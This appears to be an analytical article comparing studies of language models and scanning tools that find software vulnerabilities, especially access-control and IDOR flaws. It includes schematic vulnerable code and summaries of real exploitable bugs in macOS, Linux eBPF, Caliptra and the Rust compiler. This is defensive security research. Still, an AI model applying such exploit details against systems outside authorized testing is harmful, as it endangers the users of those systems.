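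The strongest models, including Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, had F1 scores of around 60–65% for detection. When a detection counted only if the explanation was right, their scores dropped to between 29% and 50%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, detected over 80% of the flaws with the basic prompt but correctly explained fewer than 10%. Half the samples were vulnerable, so a program that labeled every sample vulnerable would have a detection F1 score of 67%, slightly higher than the strongest models.

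Across all ten models, 30.3% of correct verdicts had a wrong explanation. This figure isn't directly comparable with the share of Lucky Hits, because it includes correct verdicts on patched code. The models were also right only slightly more often than chance, with 2,394 correct verdicts out of 4,560, and guessing would often produce correct verdicts without sound reasons.

Lu and colleagues also report how often the explanation was wrong for the five most common types of flaw:

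| Type of flaw | Basic prompt | Prompt naming the type |
|---|---|---|
| Reading outside a buffer (CWE-125) | 64% | 58% |
| Writing outside a buffer (CWE-787) | 62% | 61% |
| Other buffer errors (CWE-119) | 67% | 66% |
| Use of a null pointer (CWE-476) | 73% | 52% |
| Integer overflow (CWE-190) | 56% | 56% |

None of these is an authorization flaw, so the study doesn't test whether explanations are worse for missing permission checks. But wrong explanations were common even for familiar flaws. Using a null pointer, one of the simplest mistakes in C, had the highest error rate until the prompt named it.

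The team also read 400 explanations by hand and sorted the errors into 12 types. One of the most frequent was citing only the supporting evidence and ignoring code that refuted the conclusion, such as an existing check.

Another test bears on whether models rely on familiar patterns. Lu and colleagues rewrote 100 short synthetic programs without changing their flaws, for example by renaming variables and adding code that never runs. With the basic prompt, the F1 score for correctly explained flaws fell by an average of 27 points. Reasoning models' scores also fell, from 69% to 24% for Grok-4 and from 75% to 58% for DeepSeek-R1.

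### Newer models and code they cannot see

The models in these studies are no longer current, but newer ones still make such mistakes when they see only part of a program. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, on 64 pairs of functions, with a use-after-free in one function of each pair. Two security experts read the models' explanations. The models' verdicts were right 46–60% of the time, but the models named the right type of flaw in only 3–16% of the vulnerable functions.

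Between 19% and 34% of the answers relied on claims about code that the model had not seen. For example, Sonnet 5 judged one Linux function safe because it assumed that the kernel always calls the function with valid data, which it described as "an accepted kernel convention". The assumption may be true, but nothing in the prompt supported it. The two explanations for failure overlap here, because the model lacks information and reasons from a guess instead of reporting that it can't decide.

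In a larger test of six models on memory and resource flaws, Hu and colleagues found reasoning errors behind correct verdicts as often as behind wrong ones. A correct verdict from these models therefore did not mean that the explanation could be trusted. *VULREAD* (Mukhtar, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an earlier model, trained specifically to explain vulnerabilities, correctly flagged a function that failed to release memory but described the flaw as a use-after-free and cited an unrelated CVE. A use-after-free comes from releasing memory too early, so the explanation would send a developer looking for nearly the opposite mistake.

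### What this means for scores that count only verdicts

A detection score that ignores explanations overstates what a model has found. In the *DREA* figures, the score ranges from about a third too high, for GPT-5.2 with only the function, to more than double what it should be, for DeepSeek-V3.2 with the explorer. The overstatement also grows when a system reports flaws more readily. A researcher who compares an older model with a newer one that reports flaws more readily may therefore record an improvement that mostly disappears once someone reads the explanations.

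The effect on the gap between injection and authorization flaws is harder to determine, because none of these studies breaks down wrong explanations for both classes. Models' habit of blaming input validation suggests that authorization scores are the more inflated, since "the program doesn't validate its input" is a vague but roughly correct account of an SQL injection and a wrong one of a missing ownership check. If so, scores based on verdicts alone make the gap look narrower than it is. The low result for CWE-284 in *DREA* could be inflated too, since pair-correctness ignores explanations and the one pair that a model got right may have been a Lucky Hit.

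Wrong explanations also do more harm with authorization flaws than with memory errors. If a model reports a memory error in the right function for the wrong reason, an engineer who triggers the error will see where it happens. The explanation is most of the report for a missing permission check, because nobody can test for the flaw until they know which rule the program is supposed to break. Semgrep's precision figures are less exposed to this problem than benchmark verdicts, because Semgrep's team investigated each report by hand.

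### Access-control flaws with the explanation graded

*SBVUL* (Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues, 2026) grades models' explanations and includes some access-control flaws. The study gave four models search tools and 200 pairs of C and C++ functions from PrimeVul. A model had to identify the exact statement that an attacker could exploit, confirm it in a second pass and give an explanation that another language model judged adequate. The table compares the seven access-control and authentication flaws with the 75 cases of reading or writing outside a buffer.

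| Model | Access control and authentication | Outside a buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 or 6 of 7 | 69–84% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2 of 7 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 of 7 | 56% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0 of 7 | 33–35% |

(Opus 5.5 found six of the seven at medium reasoning effort and five at a higher setting, which did better on buffers.)

Three of the models found access control much harder than buffer errors, but Opus 5.5 showed no visible gap. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 had the same instructions and tools, so missing information can't easily explain why Opus found six flaws and Sonnet found one. If the two were equally good, a split this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. On its face, this is the best evidence in these studies that a stronger model can close the gap without being given anything extra.

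The small number of flaws is not the only reason to doubt this result. Pinzger and colleagues used Opus 5.5 to propose the statements that counted as correct answers. Two of them checked every proposal and made revisions for six functions, but the answer key probably still favors Opus 5.5's choice where several statements could reasonably count as the exploitable one. The researchers note that this is often the case with access-control flaws, because a missing permission check has no single obvious location. A model that understood the flaw but pointed to a neighboring line would have been marked wrong.

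The researchers also replaced four pairs in which the flaw was a missing statement whose effect showed only in other functions. These were the flaws most like `publish`, where the evidence is scattered. Memory may also have helped the models, since about two thirds of the 200 flaws became public in 2021 or 2022, long before these models existed. In the first pass, Opus 5.5 looked up other code only about twice per function, compared with more than 30 times for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Opus 5.5 may have needed less context to understand the flaws, or it may have recognized some of them.

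Besides finding the flaw in the vulnerable version, a model must recognize that the patched version no longer has it. Opus 5.5 confirmed at least one supposed flaw in more than half of the patched functions. At its higher setting, it judged both versions correctly in 84 of the 200 pairs, and in 73 of those it also identified and explained the real flaw. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judged both versions correctly in 59 pairs, but for the right reason in only 42.

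## Access control with 2026 frontier models and added program analysis

*DREA* and *SBVUL* gave each model the function it had to judge. A security team needs a tool that can search a whole application, and a model may do this badly even if it judges single functions well. In August, Semgrep (2026) published a test of whole-application search on four repositories. Its researchers had reviewed 275 code locations by hand and labeled 144 of them as real IDORs.

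The test compared three products: Anthropic's code scanner, Claude Security, running the model Claude Mythos; OpenAI's equivalent, Codex Security; and Semgrep's own product, Semgrep Multimodal. Semgrep Multimodal uses program analysis to list the endpoints and trace user-controlled values, then uses a language model to assess whether the permission check on each path covers the right object.

| Product | Recall | Precision |
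|---|---|---|
| Semgrep Multimodal | 59.9% | 57.5% |
| Claude Security with Mythos | 13.9% | 80.1% |
| Codex Security | 11.3% | about 40% |

(The precision for Codex Security is a calculation from its recall and its F1 score of 17.7%.)

Mythos found 20 of the 144 flaws and made about five false reports, while Multimodal found about 86 and made about 64 false reports. Multimodal found 63 flaws that Mythos missed, including 40 that it found in all three of its runs. The difference in recall is far too large to be due to chance, since Multimodal found about 60% of the flaws and the 95% Wilson interval for Mythos runs from 9% to 21%.

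### A check on the parent and a change to the child

Semgrep describes three patterns among the 63 flaws, though it doesn't count them. In one, the program checks permission for a parent object and then acts on a child object without checking that the two belong together. An endpoint for deleting invoices could have this flaw:

```
delete_invoice(org_id, invoice_id):
    if org_id not in logged_in_user().organizations: refuse
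    delete the invoice where id = invoice_id
```

Invoice 1041 belongs to organization 9, but if Mara asks to delete it at `/organization/7/invoice/1041`, the check passes because she is a member of organization 7, and the program deletes the invoice. A developer can fix the function by making the last line delete the invoice only if its identifier matches `invoice_id` and its organization matches `org_id`.

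In the second pattern, the program looks up any record the user requests without limiting the search to records the user may see. It may pass the user's name through every function for the audit log but never use it to restrict the query. In the third pattern, a user can start or approve a process that someone else owns because the program checks only that the process is ready to start.

A reader can deduce the parent-and-child flaw from the code, because the check on the organization shows the rule and the deletion breaks it. So not being told the policy can't explain why a model misses such a flaw.

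### What the comparison can support

Semgrep sells one of the three products, chose the repositories and made the labels. Neither of its two August posts explains how its researchers first found the 144 flaws. If some came from Multimodal's own reports, the list favors Multimodal.

The products were also doing different jobs. Claude Security searches for many kinds of flaw at once, as Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) acknowledges. That post compares Mythos with models that received only a prompt, and it declares Semgrep's commercial interest and leaves Multimodal out of its tables. Most of the models found more IDORs than Mythos did. These are some of the results:

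| Model with a prompt only | Recall | Precision | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.2% | 76.5% | $22.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.5% | 78.8% | $3.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 75.0% | $9.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.5% | 80.0% | $18.60 |
| GLM 5.2 | 16.0% | 82.6% | $4.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.3% | 68.0% | $17.61 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6.7% | 88.9% | $0.17 |

The ranking is less certain than it looks from these percentages. Semgrep places Mythos 15th of 17 on recall, below GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu. But GLM 5.2 cost $4.29 a run and $0.23 per real flaw, so it found about 19 real flaws, one fewer than Mythos. Its recall of 16.0% matches 19 flaws out of 119, not 144, so Semgrep apparently scored the two models against lists of different lengths. Semgrep also used a language model to match Mythos's reports to the labels, but a fixed procedure for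 the other models' reports. In June, Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) gave GLM 5.2 an F1 score of 39% on IDORs, and in August its score was 26.8%.

Small differences between models therefore mean little. Multimodal's lead over Mythos is too large for any of these problems to explain, unless the labels are heavily biased towards Multimodal.

### The scaffold and the model

In June, Semgrep ran Claude Opus 4.8 in three ways, which gives a cleaner estimate of what the scaffold adds. The model found 12.6% of the known IDORs with a carefully tuned prompt, 12.2% in Claude Security, and 43.5% in Multimodal. Precision was similar each time. The general scan in Claude Security did about as well as the targeted prompt, so its breadth may not have hurt it much. But it cost $72.55 per real flaw, compared with $0.77 for the prompt and $0.62 for Multimodal.

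Multimodal's advantage over the model alone fell from seven- or eightfold in earlier tests to 3.5-fold because Semgrep improved the prompt, which roughly doubled the models' recall. Part of the apparent value of program analysis can therefore come from better instructions.

Semgrep concludes that the scaffold matters more than the model. Its strongest evidence is that GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varied by a factor of 6.5 across three scaffolds. Sol found 24.7% of the flaws with a prompt alone, but in one scaffold it found fewer than Mythos, so a scaffold can also lower recall.

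But newer models have made large gains without one. In August, Opus 5 found 38.2% of the flaws with only a prompt, more than two and a half times as many as Opus 4.8 and not far below Multimodal's result with Opus 4.8 in June. Semgrep's *Evaluating GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra, and Sol Against GPT-5.5 for AI Code Security* reports that GPT-5.6 beat GPT-5.5 on the IDOR benchmark at every reasoning level. The gains have been uneven, since Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7.

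### Antaeus: choosing functions and supplying context

Semgrep hasn't published enough detail for outsiders to separate what each part of its hybrid contributes. Armillotta and colleagues did this for Antaeus, their system for finding logic flaws in C and C++ projects. It works in five stages:

1. Antaeus discards code that has no security-related keywords. It reduces each remaining function to its signature and the names of the functions it calls, and a language model ranks these outlines by how likely they are to matter.
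2. For each high-ranking function, it collects the code of the functions called directly, along with constants and other definitions. It adds a summary of the project, which an agent writes once, describing who uses the software, what it protects and where outside requests enter.
3. The model lists the sensitive operations in the function and the conditions that would make each one safe, and marks whether the code meets them.
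4. Antaeus looks for similar operations elsewhere in the project. If many of them have the same unmet condition, it treats the omission as normal for the project and drops the report.
5. It reports the remaining operations with their unmet conditions and the evidence.

In the libvirt function that lets a read-only client change a waiting time, the sensitive operation is changing the setting, and the unmet condition is that the caller must have write access. The fourth stage would wrongly discard a flaw that a project repeats everywhere, but in the team's test it removed about a quarter of the false reports and no real flaws.

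The test covered 35 projects, each with one known flaw. Twenty were access-control flaws (CWE-284) and 15 were information leaks. The team ran every system three times, and a report counted only if it identified the right operation and explained the flaw correctly. With Claude Opus 4.7, Antaeus found 20 of the 35 flaws in at least one run. The table gives the results for access control, calculated from the team's figures for each project.

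| System | Access-control flaws found in any run, of 20 | Average found per run | False reports per run, all 35 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, one function at a time | 6 | 5.0 | 2,009 |
| Opus 4.7 agent | 3 | 1.7 | 410 |
| Opus 4.7 agent with Antaeus's ranked list | 12 | 5.7 | 1,060 |
| Opus 4.8 agent | 6 | 3.0 | 240 |
| Opus 4.8 agent with the ranked list | 8 | 3.0 | 598 |
| Antaeus with Opus 4.7 | 13 | 12.0 | 1,732 |

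The result for the Opus 4.7 agent without the list is probably too low. In all 28 older projects, at least one of its three runs made no false reports, which suggests that an entire run failed.

Across three runs combined, an Opus 4.7 agent with the ranked list found almost as many access-control flaws as Antaeus. But it found only about half of them in any one run, because agents still examined only some of the functions on the list. Antaeus works through every function and found nearly the same flaws each time.

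Looking at every function wasn't enough by itself. The version of Opus 4.7 that judged one function at a time covered the same functions as Antaeus but found nine of the 35 flaws, while Antaeus found 20. Antaeus found 12 flaws that the other version missed and missed only one that the other version found, a split that would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time. Removing the surrounding code from Antaeus reduced its total to 13, and removing the project summary instead reduced it to 11. The model had lacked information, as the missing-information explanation predicts.

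Memorization is unlikely to explain the result. Antaeus found four of the seven flaws disclosed after the models' training data ended and 16 of the 28 older ones, or 57% in each case. Memorization may still have helped in individual cases. GPT-5.4 identified the libvirt flaw in all three runs when given only the function, which contains no sign that a read-only check is missing. Its training data may have included libvirt's conventions or the flaw itself.

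Replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 in Antaeus left the total at 20. Better context helped far more on these flaws than a slightly newer model did.

The drawback is the number of false reports. Armillotta and colleagues give a ratio of one real flaw for every 87 reports, but they compare the flaws found in any of three runs with the false reports from an average run. In an average run, there were about 100 false reports for each real flaw. Some of the reports counted as false may be real flaws that nobody has recorded, since the team knew of only one flaw per project.

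### Checking the model's account of a permission check

Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Suspected Until Inspected*, address a different weakness: a model may mistake code that only looks like a permission check for a real one. Their system, FLINT, finds broken access control in web applications written in five languages. A language model can flag any operation as suspicious, but only a separate verifier program can clear it.

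Their main example comes from a business-intelligence platform where users create access tokens for automated jobs. Simplified, the code for deleting a token looks like this:

```
delete_token(token_id):
    user = logged_in_user()
    description = {id: token_id, owner: user.id, organization: user.organization}
    if user may not delete description: refuse
    delete the token where id = token_id
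```

The function checks whether the user may delete a token with a given description, but it creates that description and lists the current user as the owner, so the check always passes. Any user who learns the identifier of another user's token can delete it and break the jobs that depend on it. The researchers showed the code to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and asked for authorization flaws, but it reported none. When they asked whether the program restricted the deletion, it cited the ineffective check.

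FLINT has the model find the endpoints, then gathers the code for each one. The model fills in a form rather than giving a verdict. The form lists each stored object the user can select, each operation on that object, and each line that supposedly restricts who may perform it. The verifier then traces every value in those lines to its origin, which may be the logged-in user, the request, a stored record or a constant. In `delete_token`, none of these values comes from the stored token, so the check can't depend on whose token it is, and the verifier rejects it.

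The verifier then confirms that each check that passes this test covers the right object and comes before the operation on every path through the code. If an operation remains unprotected, the verifier returns the reason to the model, which can cite other code as protection. The verifier tests that claim in the same way.

The team compared FLINT with other systems on 69 endpoints, testing each endpoint before and after developers fixed an access-control flaw in it. All the systems in the table used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the percentages are averages over 35 repositories.

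| System | Vulnerable versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged | Pair-correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the code FLINT selects | 46.7% | 11.1% | 36.7% |
| FLINT without verification | 71.0% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| FLINT | 85.2% | 27.2% | 62.8% |
| Codex | 97.1% | 22.9% | 74.3% |
| Claude Code | 91.9% | 12.3% | 79.6% |

Verification made a large difference to FLINT, but the two ordinary coding agents did better. The team gave each agent one endpoint, asked it to find access-control flaws and let it read the whole repository. Both agents also found the flaw in `delete_token` that the model alone had missed. FLINT's remaining advantage here is its lower cost, since Claude Code cost four to five times as much per endpoint.

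The agents could also usually tell a real fix from a fake one. The team altered 31 of the fixes so that a check was still present but the attack worked again, for example by having the program log a failed check and carry on. Claude Code flagged 27 of these, Codex 30 and FLINT 24. Claude Code both flagged the altered fix and accepted the genuine one in 24 cases, Codex in 23 and FLINT in 18.

Some of the agents' correct verdicts lacked correct explanations. On 41 endpoints with flaws that the team had discovered, Claude Code flagged 34 but identified the operation an attacker would abuse in only 21. Codex flagged 40 but identified the operation in only 23, while FLINT flagged 33 and identified it in 28. This comparison is biased toward FLINT because the team refined it while running it on the same endpoints.

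FLINT's pair-correctness fell to 29.6% with the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, partly because that model often left the list of operations empty. The team had written its prompts for the smaller model, so the result is better evidence of how closely a scaffold can depend on one model than of the models' ability.

FLINT searched 57 popular applications and found 112 previously unknown flaws, and the team confirmed each one by carrying out the attack with test accounts. In 41 of the flaws, the program checked the wrong object, as in Semgrep's parent-and-child pattern, and in 40 there was no check. So a reader who only looks for missing checks can miss a large share of real access-control flaws.

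### Working out what users are meant to do

FLINT's verifier can show that a check doesn't protect an object, but not whether the object needs protection. Two other projects try to determine that before looking for flaws.

GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities*, from March 2026, describes a framework that splits an audit into a series of small tasks for a language model. The model first divides the project into components and records each one's purpose, where outside input enters and what an ordinary user can do. It then suggests types of flaw that each component might have. In a fresh session, it checks each suggestion against the code and must give a realistic attack, with files and line numbers, before calling it a vulnerability.

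In Outline, an application for sharing documents, this process found that the endpoint for giving a group access to a document required only permission to edit the document, while the endpoint for giving a single user access required permission to manage users. Someone who could edit a document could therefore give administrator rights over it to a group they belonged to. In another case, the model identified that users could duplicate documents they had permission only to read, but classified this as harmless because they could have copied and pasted the text anyway.

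GitHub ran the framework on more than 40 repositories, using OpenAI's GPT-5 models, and published the model's verdicts by type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Suggested | Judged vulnerable by the model |
|---|---|---|
| IDOR and access control | 241 | 38 (16%) |
| Business logic | 24 | 6 (25%) |
| Cross-site scripting | 131 | 17 (13%) |
| Path traversal | 61 | 10 (16%) |
| SQL injection | 9 | 0 (0%) |

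The table only weakly supports GitHub's conclusion that language models are "particularly good at finding logic bugs". Its percentages show how often the model accepted its own suggestions before anyone checked them, so they don't measure recall or precision. Overall, the model accepted 16% of its suggestions about logic and authorization and 12% of those about technical flaws such as cross-site scripting, a modest difference. People then checked 91 distinct findings and judged 19 to be serious, 52 real but minor and 20 false, but GitHub doesn't break these results down by type.

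The results show that a model with this framework can find serious authorization flaws in widely used software. In WooCommerce, which runs online shops, any customer with an account could view guests' orders, including their names, addresses and phone numbers. GitHub didn't run the same models without the framework, so we don't know how much the framework contributed.

XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, infers access rules from a running application instead of from its code. *Getting to “Should I?”, Instead of “Can I?”* (Muñoz, 2026) describes how XBOW's agents log in under different roles, such as manager and ordinary user, and browse normally while recording what each role can do. Other agents then look for ways to reach data across role boundaries. For each suspected IDOR, a model lists the arguments for and against calling it a vulnerability and compares them with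 the recorded behavior. In an earlier version, the model argued without these records, so it had to guess what the application was supposed to allow.

Muñoz writes that the change reduced false reports but gives no figures, and the account is also an advertisement. The idea is sound where an application's menus reflect its policy. In MITRE's invoice example, the menu lists only a user's own invoices, so an agent that browsed normally would learn the rule that the endpoint fails to enforce. The agent would learn less about an interface without menus. If a page displays data that the owner meant to hide, the agent may also record that as normal.

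### Failing to look and failing to judge

The high precision and low recall suggest that models now evaluate the permission checks they examine well, but examine too few endpoints. Semgrep takes this view and reports that models miss up to 90% of the endpoints in a repository.

Yang and colleagues' results provide the best support. DeepSeek V4 Flash found 6.7% of Semgrep's IDORs when it had to search whole repositories. Its successor, V4.1 Flash, flagged more than 90% of the vulnerable endpoints when the team ran it in a coding agent and directed it to each one. The two tests used different flaws, and the fixes in the second were public, so memorization may have helped. But the difference is very large for two versions of a small, cheap model.

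In *Grounded or Gamed?*, Semgrep also tested whether the models' IDOR reports were based on sound reasoning. Adding the missing check made the report disappear every time. Renaming variables and functions to remove hints left between 78% and 100% of the reports in place, depending on the model. The reports therefore seem to have been based on the actual flaws, though the flaws found in this repository were mostly simple.

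High precision is weaker evidence, because the models select which flaws to report. A model that reports only high-confidence findings will usually be right about them, even if it would misjudge the other endpoints. Systems that examine everything make more mistakes. Multimodal's precision was 57.5%, and Antaeus produced about 50 false reports per project.

A model can also miss a flaw when it is looking at the right code. Antaeus's ranking kept every vulnerable function, so Opus 4.7 examined all 20 access-control flaws with context, but it failed to explain seven of them in any run. On Semgrep's hardest repository, Multimodal found only two of the 19 IDORs that every unaided model had missed, even though it lists endpoints systematically.

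Poor coverage may not be specific to authorization either. On that same repository, GLM 5.2 found 22% of the IDORs over five scans but 5.6% of the server-side request forgery flaws. The second figure could be a single flaw out of 18, which is too few to show that IDORs are easier. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test with a file inclusion flaw in phpIPAM, a tool for managing network addresses. Frontier models found it inconsistently, while a small local model that went through the repository file by file found it every time. If poor coverage also makes models overlook familiar flaws, improving it would raise recall on both classes and might leave the gap between them unchanged.

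Researchers could separate the two failures by running one model twice on the same labeled applications, first letting it search freely and then sending it to every endpoint in turn. Recording which files it opened would show whether it missed a flaw because it never read the code or because it misjudged what it read. The second run would have to include all the safe endpoints. Claude Code flagged 12% of the fixed endpoints in Yang and colleagues' test, and at that rate it would make nearly 100 false reports on an application with 800 safe endpoints. The runs would be affordable, since the agent cost less than three cents per endpoint with DeepSeek's model. Including injection flaws from the same applications would show whether full coverage helps more with authorization flaws than with familiar classes.

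## Finding the unwritten rule: Anthropic's logic-bug experiment

A model that examines every endpoint in an application still has to know which rule each one should enforce. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) tested how much that knowledge matters. The researchers gave a model the source code of programs with known bugs, sometimes with a statement of the rule that the program broke and sometimes without.

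In the study, a logic bug is behavior that conflicts with invariants, the implicit rules for how software should work. The term is broader than "logic vulnerability" because it includes bugs that no attacker could exploit.

### Twenty-one bugs with known repairs

The test used 21 bugs that became public between 2016 and 2026. Nine were in the database SQLite, eight in image-png, a library for PNG images, three in zstd and one in Brotli, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*. (Zstd and Brotli compress data.)

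An invented example shows what such a bug can look like. Suppose a program reads the size of a PNG image like this:

```
read_size(file):
    width = next number in file
    height = next number in file
    if width == 0: reject the file
    return width, height
```

The PNG standard forbids a width or height of zero, but this function checks only the width. If a file gives a height of zero, the program returns an empty image instead of an error, which violates the invariant that every accepted image has at least one row and one column. The program doesn't crash or access memory illegally, so a memory checker reports nothing.

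Anthropic used the developers' patches to grade the model. The model received the unpatched code but not the patch, and submitted inputs meant to trigger a bug. The grader ran each input on the patched and unpatched versions, and counted the bug as found if their outputs or return values differed. In the example, a file with a height of zero would count, because only the patched version would reject it.

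The researchers ran each method three times on each bug and gave credit if any run succeeded. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. They scored each run after it ended, so the model couldn't use the grader to test its guesses.

This test is harder to pass than one that accepts a verdict of "vulnerable", but it doesn't check the model's explanation. The researchers assumed that a successful input reflected correct reasoning about the invariant. But with 1,000 attempts, a model could submit many kinds of odd file, including one with no rows, and succeed without identifying the rule. Unsuccessful inputs aren't penalized, so the scores measure recall, not precision.

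### The four methods

In *agentic code review*, the model reads the source code and looks for mistakes. When reviewing `read_size`, it might notice that the program checks the width but not the height.

In an *informal correctness proof*, the model tries to argue step by step that the program always obeys the invariant, and a gap in the argument points to a possible bug. To prove that `read_size` returns only positive numbers, the model has to explain why each number must be positive, but it can't do so for the height. The argument is in ordinary prose, so no program checks it. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by contrast, Claude formally proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

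*LLM-assisted fuzzing* combines a fuzzer with checks that the model writes, such as an alarm that goes off when the height is zero. It resembles property-based testing. Anthropic explains elsewhere that in this kind of testing, a developer states a general property of the code and a tool searches for an input that breaks it. For example, saving data and reading it back should give the original data.

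*Symbolic execution* runs a program on unknowns instead of actual values. An engine records the conditions that each path through the code places on the unknowns, and a solver looks for values that meet them. For `read_size`, the solver would check whether any file can pass the width check and still have a height of zero. In Anthropic's version, a language model directs the process.

### Results with and without the invariant

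Anthropic tested all four methods with Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later release, Mythos is the version of the company's most capable model with looser safeguards on cybersecurity work, and only vetted users have direct access to it. The table shows how many of the 21 bugs each method found.

| Method | Without the invariant | With the invariant |
|---|---|---|
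| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 |
| Assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The model found the 13 bugs counted under symbolic execution while reading the code, and the symbolic execution engine confirmed only two of them.

The invariant's effect is unlikely to be due to chance. With the invariant, code review found at least nine bugs it had missed without it, and missed at most one it had found. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time or less. Proofs found 13 more bugs with the invariant and lost none. The difference between code review and proofs is much less certain. Without the invariant, code review found three more bugs than proofs did, and chance would produce a lead of that size at least a quarter of the time.

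When given the invariant, Mythos 5 could almost always work out how the program broke it and construct an input to demonstrate the failure. When the model failed without the invariant, it probably went wrong earlier, in deciding which rule to test and where.

With fuzzing, by contrast, knowing the rule barely helped. Someone still has to turn the rule into a check that a computer can run, and the fuzzer has to generate an input that reaches that check. Random inputs rarely satisfy several narrow conditions at once.

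### The invariant as a hint

Stating a rule also tells the model where to look. An invariant about how SQLite compares dates, for example, would rule out nearly all of its more than 150,000 lines of code. The improvement from 11 bugs to 20 may therefore come partly from having less code to search.

Evidence suggests that a shorter search can help a great deal. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the personal blog *I've done some things*, describes a benchmark of nine bugs that Mythos had discovered. Several other models could identify all nine when the prompt pointed to the bug and described what to look for. Yang and colleagues directed coding agents to single endpoints, and these agents also did well without being given the applications' policies.

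The invariant also revealed which bug would be graded. *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Anthropic's runs, across all models and methods, turned up 316 other bugs in the same old versions of the software. Developers already knew about or had fixed 189 of these, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127. A model that found one of the 316 but missed the benchmark bug received no credit. The scores without the invariant therefore understate how well the model finds logic bugs in general, and the gap between the two conditions overstates how much it depends on being given the rule.

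Anthropic could separate these effects with two more conditions. In one, it would tell the model which function contains the bug but not which rule the bug breaks. In the other, it would give the model a long list of invariants, only one of which the program breaks. The list is closer to what a company could supply, since a company may know its own rules but doesn't know which ones its software breaks.

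### Nine models without the invariant

Anthropic also ran code review without the invariant on nine models. Five of the results, with Wilson intervals calculated from the counts, were:

| Model | Bugs found, of 21 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 1–23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 11–45% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 11 | 32–72% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13 | 41–79% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 15 | 50–86% |

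The test is too small to rank the three best models, but the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5.2 is far too large to be due to chance. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and Mythos 5.2 about fourteen months later, in November 2026. Over that period, Anthropic's best odds of success on bugs that break rules nobody had stated to the model rose fiftyfold, from 1:20 to 5:2.

That is strong evidence that models are improving on more than familiar kinds of flaws. It doesn't show that the gap has narrowed, because Anthropic didn't test the same models on SQL injection or another familiar class.

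Memorization could account for some of the improvement. All the bugs were public, and a newer model's training data is more likely to include them. To check, the researchers asked each model about the 21 bugs without showing it any code, and Antipov reports that newer models remembered some of the older bugs. At least nine of Mythos 5.2's 15 successes would have to come from memory before chance could plausibly explain its lead over Sonnet 4.5.

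Memory of past bug reports is less of a problem for the comparison with and without the invariant, because both conditions used the same model. It could still have had some effect, since stating the rule might remind the model of a report it had seen.

Mythos 5 found 20 bugs through code review when given the invariant, while the newer Mythos 5.2 found 15 without it. The missing-information explanation predicts that order, but a difference of five bugs could be chance, and the older model also had the hint.

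### New flaws in macOS, Caliptra, Linux and Rust

In a separate round, Anthropic looked for unreported bugs. It found one in macOS and one in Caliptra through code review, and many in the Linux kernel and the Rust compiler through informal proofs.

The macOS flaw, CVE-2026-43783, most resembles an authorization vulnerability. It was in DesktopServicesHelper, a program that runs with full administrator rights and performs tasks for the Finder, the Mac's file manager. According to Antipov, any local user could change who owned system files and then take control of the computer. Apple attributed the flaw to a race condition, a mistake in the timing of two operations, and fixed it in macOS Tahoe 26.6. An attack like this doesn't corrupt memory, so protections against memory errors don't stop it.

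Caliptra is an open-source hardware module that verifies a chip's firmware (its built-in software) before the chip runs it. CVE-2026-11835 let an attacker swap the firmware after Caliptra had verified it but before it loaded. The program checked one thing and used another, as in the restaurant menu example that Konstantinov and Iarlykanova describe. Caliptra's developers have fixed the vulnerability.

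Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the kernel. A component called the verifier first analyzes each program and must reject any that could access memory unsafely. Claude found more than 100 cases in which the verifier's analysis was unsound. In CVE-2026-98041, which had been in the kernel since 2020, the verifier correctly determined that a pointer could not be zero but applied this to a comparison of only its lower 32 bits, which can all be zero even when the full 64-bit pointer is not. The verifier therefore presumably ruled out a path that a program could take. It then accepted a dangerous memory read that let a local user gain higher privileges.

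The Rust compiler is similarly meant to reject any program that could use invalid memory, unless the programmer has marked the code as unsafe. Claude found several dozen ways to break Rust's guarantees. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-line program that takes a reference to an element of a nested array and, while calculating the element's position, destroys the inner array. The compiler accepts the program, which then reads memory it has already released.

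Rust contributors traced that bug to a version from April 2019, and it was still open on 3 December 2026. Rust's maintainers count about 178 similar open issues. Nicholas Carlini, one of the study's researchers, is not a Rust expert, and experienced Rust developers verified the bug before he filed it. Other candidate bugs have yet to be verified.

These discoveries show that the methods work outside the benchmark. They are weaker evidence that a model can infer an unwritten rule, because the rule broken in each case was already well known. The eBPF verifier exists to block unsafe programs, and Caliptra exists to stop a chip from running unverified firmware. The permission rule that macOS broke, that an ordinary user must not take over system files, applies on almost every computer. For Rust, Anthropic asked Claude to prove that safe code is type-safe, which in effect gave Claude the rule.

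### Writing assumptions into the code

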